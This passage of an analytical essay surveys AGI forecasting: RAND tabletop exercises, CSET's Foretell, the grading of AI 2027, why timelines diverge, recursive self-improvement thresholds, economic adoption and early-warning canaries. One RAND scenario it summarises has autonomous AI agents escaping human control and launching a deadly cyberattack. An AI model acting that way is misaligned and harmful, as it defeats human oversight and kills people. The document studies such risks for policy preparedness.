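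*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise format in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, to discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss what to recommend, then discuss it again after receiving news that usually makes the crisis worse.

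*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs that began with intelligence reports of a Chinese plan to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. This premise resembles the kind of government race that the Centre for Future Generations discarded. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

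The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players also disagreed about the main danger. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

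They also had to judge whether the company's claim was true. A government that can't test such a claim itself has to let the company decide what counts as AGI, even though the company is asking for help.

Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise faced a cyberattack that took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. If China had launched it, players thought they should mobilise to deter further Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they would need China's help to shut down networks quickly, and they couldn't do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible.

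Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Finding such measures is one of the best uses of a scenario exercise, because an agency can start on them before anyone knows which forecast is right.

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 player places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. One group consisted entirely of officials, and another had only one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 119 participants in ten runs about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

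These results show what informed people ask for in a crisis, but are weak evidence about which crisis to expect. A group that has just spent an hour working through a scenario about rogue AI agents will naturally want tools against them. The results also depend on RAND's analysts, who decide from written notes which judgments mattered most. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, which fairly describes what the exercises can support.

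### Forecasting the signs of a scenario

In 2020 CSET tried to connect scenarios to forecasts through a project called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) began with three scenarios for 2025. In the first, tension between the United States and China rose while the AI industry boomed. In the second, the industry boomed and tension fell. In the third, tension rose while the industry declined and came to rely on defence money. The paper omitted a fourth, in which tension fell and the industry declined, because experts thought it unlikely.

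They broke each future down into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it, and found measurable quantities for each. To measure rising tension, they used trade, visas for highly accomplished Chinese workers, American public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, who predicted these quantities.

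The researchers then compared the crowd's forecast $F$ with a projection $P$ from past data:

$$T = \frac{F - P}{W}$$

Here $W$ is the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. Dividing by it makes a departure count for more when the past trend was steady. For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of greater tension. The other three measures scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

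The crowd also expected defence spending on AI research to rise faster than its trend. Page and colleagues concluded that the two tense futures were the most likely. They didn't calculate an overall score for each future, because with so few measures a score would mostly have magnified errors.

This method detects surprises, so it can miss a scenario that develops as expected. If tension had been rising steadily for years and the crowd expected it to keep rising, the departure from the trend would be zero, even though the tense future was still approaching. An analyst therefore needs to look at the trend as well as the departure from it.

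Foretell reported that on the first 16 questions of this kind to resolve, the crowd's average error was 0.28 on the standardised scale, significantly lower than the error from projecting past data. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* cautions that some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. But the trade forecast turned out badly. Trade in goods with China was about $650 billion in 2021, almost exactly on the old trend, according to the US Census Bureau.

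In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme that supports US government decisions, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*.

### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a single detailed story covering 2025 to 2027. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with $10^{27}$ FLOP and builds data centres that could support a training run ten times as large. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. The story draws on the project's formal models of AI progress but also includes politics, money and public opinion.

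Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They compared the actual pace of change in each measured quantity with the pace in the scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

Grading the scenario by pace gives a different impression from grading it by score. It predicted that coding agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 was at 80% in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% on 29 September. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls this remarkably close. But the prediction looked only about five months ahead, and after almost six months AI still hadn't reached 85%. Faulty tests in the benchmark may partly explain the miss.

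Another low grade resulted mostly from a mismatched comparison. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers but compared the new estimate with the old prediction, which made progress look very slow. Company revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. The race was also closer than predicted, with the leading American companies zero to two months apart, according to a passage from the grading quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

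If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, and the story would end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would end around December 2028. Both calculations assume that the ratio stays constant, but METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this.

It would have been better if outsiders had done the official grading, because the authors had an obvious interest in the result and had to decide how to score ambiguous predictions. They did at least publish a grade that showed events moving more slowly than their scenario predicted.

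### Does a detailed story mislead?

Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely but can make it more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the ending is probable.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

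*AI 2027* is also easy to mistake for its authors' median forecast because the year is in the title, although they said repeatedly that the story ran faster than their median expectation.

The argument for writing such a story anyway is that its detail shows readers the forecaster's assumptions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy and lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check these examples.

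Because the AI Futures Project published a scenario, readers could grade its forecast in February 2026, almost two years before the scenario was due to end. They could see that revenue was ahead of the scenario, benchmark scores were behind it, and the race was tighter than expected. If the project had published only "superhuman AI in 2027", they would have had nothing to grade at that point.

Detail in a scenario is useful as long as readers don't mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Presenting several scenarios together probably helps. Some of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios share the same opening years and split at a particular event, so readers can see that the same early news could precede very different endings. An official who has only *AI 2027* can do something similar by changing one assumption, such as the size of the leading company's advantage, and working out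 what would happen next.

Sarma and colleagues recommend including inconvenient futures among the scenarios, because preparations for a demanding future often work in milder ones too. That was true of the infrastructure defences that RAND's players wanted, but not of mobilising against China, which would have made it much harder to get the cooperation they needed against a rogue AI.

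## Why informed people give such different dates

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel dated AGI to 2050. Both had seen the same models and charts. Some of the 22-year gap arises because they answered different questions, and changing the panel's question one step at a time until it matches Kokotajlo's shows roughly how much. This comparison assumes a panellist who holds all the median views.

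**Conditions.** Her 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which she thinks is only 80% likely. Without that assumption, her even-odds date is about 2057, so removing it widens the gap. Kokotajlo's date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's question sets no conditions, so a panellist who expects strict regulation will already have allowed for it. Nobody has published the panel's date without slowdowns, so this part of the gap can't be measured.

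The panel's AGI must be on sale for no more than a set price, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. An automated coder only has to satisfy the managers of one company. Release, price cuts and arguments among experts might take about two years, though this is a guess. Adding those two years returns her date to 2055.

The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different milestones. The panel's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last one AI can do. Kokotajlo's milestone, an automated coder, covers only one. Nobody asked the panel when AI would reach that milestone, but the panel's forecast of time horizons can be used to estimate a date. The median expert's forecast for 2026 has the 80% horizon doubling every seven months, from 1.5 hours in April. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of about a year, or 2,000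 working hours. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, AI would get there in mid-2032.

**Reliability.** She may not accept an AI that fails one time in five. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, requiring 99% success instead of 80% adds about 5.5 doublings, or a little over three years at the doubling pace she assumes.

| What the panellist is dating | Even odds by | Years after mid-2028 |
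|---|---|---|
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 22 |
| AGI, without that condition | about 2057 | 29 |
| The same system, unreleased and with no vote | about 2055 | 27 |
| An automated coder that succeeds 99% of the time | 2035 | 7 |
| An automated coder that succeeds 80% of the time | 2032 | 4 |

Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time (four months instead of seven) accounts for about 32 months of the last four years of difference between the dates, and his expectation that doublings will keep getting shorter accounts for the other 16. On both points, the 2026 measurements have so far fit his assumptions better than the panel's.

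The other 20 years remain, though, between the third and fourth rows, in the step from a machine that can take over one company's programming to one that can do every desk job. Kokotajlo thinks that step is short, because AI that can program will soon do AI research and then improve itself. The panellist's numbers imply that it takes two decades, but they may also be inconsistent, since nobody made her compare them.

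### A map of the disagreement

Sarma and colleagues trace the disputes to three cruxes: whether present methods are enough to reach AGI, how fast AI improves once it does AI research, and how fast new capabilities change the economy. They then sort forecasters by their answers:

| Type | Main belief | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present architectures are enough with small improvements, and AI will speed up its own development | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
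| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps, but AI also needs some targeted new ideas | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Capability may come quickly, but firms and governments absorb it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Language models drafted the text, so it is safer to use as a guide to the arguments than as evidence for either side, and each claim needs checking against the paper it came from. The types are also idealised. An economic sceptic can expect AGI in 2030, and a panel's median of 2050 may not match any member's view, since half could have said 2035 and half 2065.

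### Are present methods enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known maximalist. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he expected models to reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. People who agree with him rely on scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) refined. Each time developers multiply compute and data by a given factor, the model's prediction error falls by a predictable proportion. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has found a theoretical reason for it to stop at any particular size.

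They can also point to earlier objections that proved wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 got it right the following year.

LeCun's general argument doesn't depend on that example. In a 2022 paper he argued that AI needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use for planning, and that it should learn this model from observation. His proposed design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than the next word. But his dates haven't always been so far from Amodei's. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. That puts them perhaps eight years apart, less than their public quarrel suggests.

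Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, states the objection more bluntly, saying that AGI will require new ideas as well as better code. A maximalist can accept this and still predict an early date by replying that AI will find the new ideas. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger sceptical view that rules out this reply. In their version, present systems may be unable to reach AGI and also unable to invent whatever would. Someone who believes both has good reason to expect a wait of decades, because progress then depends on a conceptual breakthrough by people.

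Some of the evidence that each side used in 2023 was weaker than it looked. Some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed that the jump often came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and scores only if every digit is right. When its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its score jumps from 11% to 60%, even though nothing in the model changed suddenly. This finding undermines the claim that scaling produces abilities without warning, and supports the maximalists' claim that it produces steady progress.

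**Data** is the most concrete limit. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly got round this with reinforcement learning, but mainly in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. How much the limit matters therefore depends on how far skill in those subjects carries over to others.

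**Reliability** has improved more slowly than peak performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned inconsistently over several steps. The models they tested are long out of date, but Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents still often fail at fairly short pieces of real research work. Maximalists see reliability as another measure that is improving, while sceptics see the failures as a symptom of something missing. More failures of the same kind won't show which of them is right.

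**Learning on the job** seems the best remaining argument against the maximalists. A new lawyer is far more useful after six months because she has learned how her clients think and which colleagues to ask. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it has to work from notes and whatever else fits in its context. Good notes may be enough. But if every occupation relies on a lot of unwritten knowledge, AI might have to acquire it slowly, one workplace at a time, and the panellist's two-decade forecast would start to look reasonable.

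Test results in 2025 and 2026 favoured the maximalists. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from around 10% to 37% by early 2026, and AI has since solved most of the ARC-AGI puzzles that people had cited as a fundamental obstacle. Sceptics who expected scores to level off were wrong, but those who expected ordinary jobs to stay mostly unautomated despite high scores have not yet been refuted.

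Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if testers use unfamiliar problems instead of the usual benchmarks. Measuring improvement as well as performance level would also help. An employer could give an AI system and a new recruit the same unfamiliar job for a month and compare how much each improves between the first week and the fourth. LeCun and Marcus would have a strong case if the AI started well but didn't improve, while their objection would hardly seem to apply to desk work if the AI improved as the recruit did.

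### Does AI research speed itself up?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The most prominent recent version of this argument is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which 22 researchers wrote in September 2026. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), they include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

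The 22 researchers start from the fact that AI can be copied. A company could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now employs thousands, and an improvement to the model would improve every copy at once. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Tom Davidson's view that the top people driving the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".

Whether the loop speeds up depends on $r$, the return to research. If doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, $r$ is 1. A Chinese press account, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the 22 researchers cite central estimates of $r$ between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

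Both conditions are very uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the 22 researchers accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns could stop the process. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that they also call their evidence preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

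#### What 26% means

Their best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which says that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if Claude leads the tasks that matter least.

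Sarma and colleagues also caution that if ideas get harder to find, a company may need to automate more of its research each year just to maintain its pace. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

The 22 researchers write that OpenAI's systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days to do. But in OpenAI's own October data, agents working without help failed most research tasks of even four to eight hours, so "routinely" can't mean reliably and alone.

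#### A threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more precise question: is the loop strong enough to keep accelerating if nobody adds people or chips? They follow one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index around the loop. A better model raises research effort by a proportion $\varepsilon$. That raises software efficiency by $r\varepsilon$, and on past data each unit of efficiency (measured in natural logarithms) is worth about 6.5 points. The acceleration sustains itself if the first point produces more than one further point:

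$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

They take $r$ to be 1 because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. That means $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 15%. Anthropic would meet that threshold if a model one point better made its research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual value relies on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI probably didn't speed programmers up at all. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%.

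They think the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, and there is good reason to distrust self-reports. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, Becker and colleagues at METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, while believing it had made them 20% faster. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, the 22 researchers' estimates of $r$ are higher than 1. Putting both ranges into the formula gives the number of further points that each point produces:

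| Productivity gain since February 2025 | If $r$ = 1 | If $r$ = 1.2 | If $r$ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |

Only the most favourable pair of assumptions takes the loop past 1, so the evidence so far is against a self-sustaining acceleration, though the margin is too small to be reassuring. This assumes that the two papers mean the same thing by the return to research, as they appear to. The figures are averages since early 2025, and the effect of a point has probably been rising.

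AI could more than double the pace of progress even if the loop stays below the threshold for an explosion, and METR's November finding is compatible with that. At 0.56, each point gained from new chips or people leads to 0.56 more, then 0.31, then 0.18, and the total approaches about 2.3.

The two papers also answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how the loop has worked while people did most of the research, whereas the 22 researchers mainly ask what happens once AI does all of it. An official can accept both answers, and should then ask how quickly AI is taking over the research.

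#### Delays and bottlenecks

An outsider might not notice the threshold being crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. If each development cycle produced 1.05 times the gain of the one before, the gain per cycle would be only 28% higher after five cycles, a change that noise in benchmark scores could easily hide. Progress can also be rapid with the number well below 1, if it comes mainly from money and chips.

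*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If each new model takes six months to build, however capable its builders are, and successive models bring gains of 2, 4 and 8 times, capability rises 64-fold in 18 months. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite on a particular date, as it does in some economic models. The shortest possible training run may therefore matter as much to a forecaster as the value of $r$.

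Sceptics most often mention compute as the bottleneck that could stop the loop. In 2024, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments, according to an estimate by You (2025). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to measure how well researchers can replace chips, but the results were inconclusive. Nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. If they do, extra researchers soon run out of useful work.

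Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggests that AI will first find improvements that are easy to test, such as better prompts and harnesses. It will do worse at pretraining, where a researcher may wait a long time to learn whether an idea works at full size. Progress on benchmarks could then be fast at first and slow down when the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that a computer can check than across the whole range of useful work. If so, Kokotajlo's automated coder would arrive before the panellist's AGI.

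Marcus thinks Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. That was a fair description in June, but it is now out of date because Anthropic has since published the 26% figure. In an earlier comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview also beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd took the middle position in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it very unlikely that research will reach 100 times its normal speed within a few years, even counting the time that training takes. Someone can agree with that and still expect research to become three or five times faster, which would be enough to disrupt a government's plans.

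In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Even these forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because an AI system could build its successor without effective compute growing any faster, which would meet Clark's condition but not the METR study's.

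AI companies have the three figures that would do most to settle the matter: how fast their software is becoming more efficient; how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents; and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If efficiency began growing faster while the number of people and chips did not, the loop would be the likely cause. Two of the economists write in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

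### From capability to economic effect

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and that its effects will unfold over decades. They divide the path from capability to effect into stages, and separate people's first use of a product from the later adaptation of organisations and customs. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model removes only the delays that came from the model. For example, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

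Leopold Aschenbrenner and others reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could install itself. It could read a firm's documents, learn its procedures and connect itself to the old software, much as a good new employee does. If so, the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide, because people had to reorganise the factory around those tools, whereas AI could do some of the reorganising. The argument seems right for work that already happens on a computer, but it is much weaker where the delay comes from a licensing board, a union agreement or a shortage of robots.

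Firms have so far reported little effect from AI. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 executives about the previous three years, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024, though most of the agents that now worry people came out after that.

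Yet AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. The statistics may miss some of AI's benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and estimated that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them. Effects also vary sharply by task. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but markedly worse work on tasks just outside them. A firm that can't tell in advance which tasks are which may gain on some, lose on others and report no overall change.

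Both sides can accept this evidence without changing their views. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend years on training and reorganisation that look like pure cost. Weak figures today fit that pattern, but they also fit a technology that will never matter very much. Sarma and colleagues conclude that this crux may not resolve gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects to readers who moved towards the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis doesn't depend on how good one model is. That objection is consistent with the thesis, but it means supporters have to say which facts about adoption would count against their view.

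Economists could measure the delay between the release of a capability and a detectable change in the output of firms that use it, and compare that delay across successive generations of models. The delay should shrink if AI is starting to install itself, but stay about the same however good the models get if law and habit determine how fast firms adopt AI. Economists should count finished output, because AI can multiply drafts and lines of code without firms selling more.

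The economy also affects AI capability, which RAND's map tends to obscure by treating the two as separate. Revenue helps pay for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Slow adoption or public hostility could therefore delay AGI, even if Amodei is right that existing methods are enough to reach it.

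### Reasons that have nothing to do with AI

Some forecasters start from trends and others from mechanisms. Those who start from the trend in METR's chart see that it has continued through several changes of method, and assume developers will overcome the next obstacle as they did the last. Those who start from mechanisms list what AI still lacks and ask who will supply it. The two groups can agree on the chance of overcoming each obstacle and still disagree on the chance of overcoming them all. Suppose there are six obstacles, each with an 85% chance of being overcome within five years. The chance of overcoming all six in that time is $0.85^6$, or 38%, if they are independent, but 85% if one cause such as scaling would remove them all together.

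The people who started from trends have done better on benchmarks since 2022, though that is a weak reason to trust them about 2040.

The dates also depend on who is asked. Half of the AI Digest's readers expected HLMI by 2030, while AI Impacts' pooled date from conference authors was 2042. Profession seems to explain little, since LEAP's computer scientists and economists gave similar answers. Interest in the subject probably explains more. People who think AGI is close are more likely to read a newsletter about it, join a frontier company or take up forecasting it, so surveys of any of those groups will produce early dates. Excluding them would leave mostly people who haven't thought much about the question.

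Commercial incentives may also affect forecasts. Amodei has written that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". An investor who believes this should pay a great deal for the leading company, so its chief executive has a commercial reason to say it, whether or not it is true. Technology firms are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, far more than in any earlier AI boom (Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s, received about $500 million over a decade). Some analysts treat this spending as a forecast backed by money. It is some evidence, but a firm that sees only a small chance of AGI may also spend heavily to avoid letting a rival build it first.

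Developers' interests can also distort the measurements. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking based on users' votes, and the version it released was substantially different.

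Sceptics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. A writer who has told subscribers for years that deep learning is hitting a wall stands to lose some of them if he changes his mind. People also sometimes argue against their apparent interests. Several of the 22 researchers work for companies that would have to accept inspectors under their proposals. A cynic can answer that inspectors would burden smaller competitors more, or that warning about a product's power also advertises it. These arguments never end, because people can find a motive for any forecast. Asking a forecaster who has a stake for the data is more productive, especially when the forecaster's company holds data that outsiders can't get.

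Forecasts can also help make themselves true. Gordon Moore said his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every manufacturer knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon attracts money and talented people, which brings AGI closer, but it may also attract regulators, who could delay it. Two analysts who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates because they disagree about whether people will respond to the forecast by speeding up development or slowing it down.

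## Early warning signs and triggers for policy

An official can look for developments that would show a capability is getting close, even if she never finds out which forecaster has the best account of AI progress. Cremer and Whittlestone call these early warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air affected them before it affected people. To act on a warning, she also needs a trigger, which is an observable result, chosen in advance, that starts a review or a policy action.

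### Finding a canary

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a three-step method. The organisers first choose an event to watch for and ask experts what would have to happen before it. They ask each expert only about her own subject, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist describes what people can do that machines can't. The organisers then reword each limitation as a milestone.

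Next, the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means at least that progress on the first allows further progress on the second. The experts can agree on a stricter meaning, such as that the second is impossible without the first. If they can't agree on an arrow, they vote.

The last step is to pick the canaries, which are either milestones with many arrows leading out of them or bottlenecks that every route to something important must pass through.

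Suppose a tax authority wants to know when AI will be able to keep a small firm's books for a year without help. Its experts agree on six milestones:

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Milestones that depend on it, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reads messy invoices correctly | C | 3 (C, E, F) |
| B. Keeps usable notes for weeks | C, D, E | 4 (C, D, E, F) |
| C. Notices wrong figures | E | 2 (E, F) |
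| D. Asks for missing papers | F | 1 (F) |
| E. Corrects earlier entries | F | 1 (F) |
| F. Closes one month's accounts unaided | The full year's books | 0 |

More abilities depend on keeping notes than on any other ability, so note-keeping is the canary, or early warning sign. Closing a month's accounts is a bottleneck, but it comes too late to give much warning.

The result is fragile. If one expert persuades the others that AI can spot wrong figures without notes, the arrow from B to C disappears, and B ties with A at three dependants. The authority could test that arrow by giving an AI system the same accounts with and without the notes. Counting arrows also doesn't show how long each step will take.

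Cremer and Whittlestone's own map, for HLMI, is much larger. They drew it themselves from Cremer's interviews, without the group of experts their method calls for, and they describe it as an illustration. It has three canaries:

- **Separable representations.** A system can represent features separately, the ability at issue in Cremer's question about abstraction. Cremer and Whittlestone think this underlies grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
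- **Flexible memory.** A system can store knowledge, find it again and revise it. This leads to five more abilities: reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continually, drawing analogies, and coping with environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.
- **Positing unobservables.** A system can reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as somebody's intentions. This depends on concept formation and supports causal reasoning.

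If we follow only the arrows described here, separable representations have 11 dependants, flexible memory has five and positing unobservables has one. An agency that could watch only one of the three should apparently choose separable representations.

### Do abilities arrive in order?

A milestone is useful as an early warning only if there is an agreed test for whether it has been reached. An agency waiting for neural networks to develop separable representations would have noticed chatbots before it noticed the milestone. AI systems mastered grammar and then much of mathematics while researchers were still arguing about whether the networks had such representations at all. Perhaps the networks had acquired them and nobody had a test that could show it, or perhaps grammar never required them.

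The part of the map about memory has been more accurate. Deployed models still rely mostly on notes instead of learning continually, as one would expect if they lack flexible memory. But the map also places analogies after flexible memory, and AI has already solved most of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which largely involve spotting abstract similarities. So either a file of notes counts as flexible memory or that order is wrong.

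Abilities can also arrive together. In another illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone imagined watching for AI that could manipulate voters. They supposed that people stop talking to bots once they recognise them, so better language skills would be the bottleneck, and a narrower skill such as sentiment analysis (judging the mood of a text) might be the canary. Large language models then improved at sentiment analysis, conversation and persuasive writing through the same training, so a regulator using one of these skills as a warning of the others would have had almost no notice. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between milestones, and they suggest adding time estimates to future maps.

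*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that named three "canaries", or early warning signs, for AGI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots have met the third since about 2023, but here too nobody had agreed what a government should do if one of the three appeared.

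More recent candidate warning signs are easier to measure. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers most often named coding as the milestone that would change their minds, and several cited METR's time horizons. One wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Two named another sign, companies keeping their best models for internal use to gain an advantage in research. If that happens, public benchmark results will lag behind the companies' best models, and an agency that watches only released models will get its warning late. The agency could ask a company about an unusually long gap between releases, though a delay may only mean that a training run failed.

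### From a warning to a trigger

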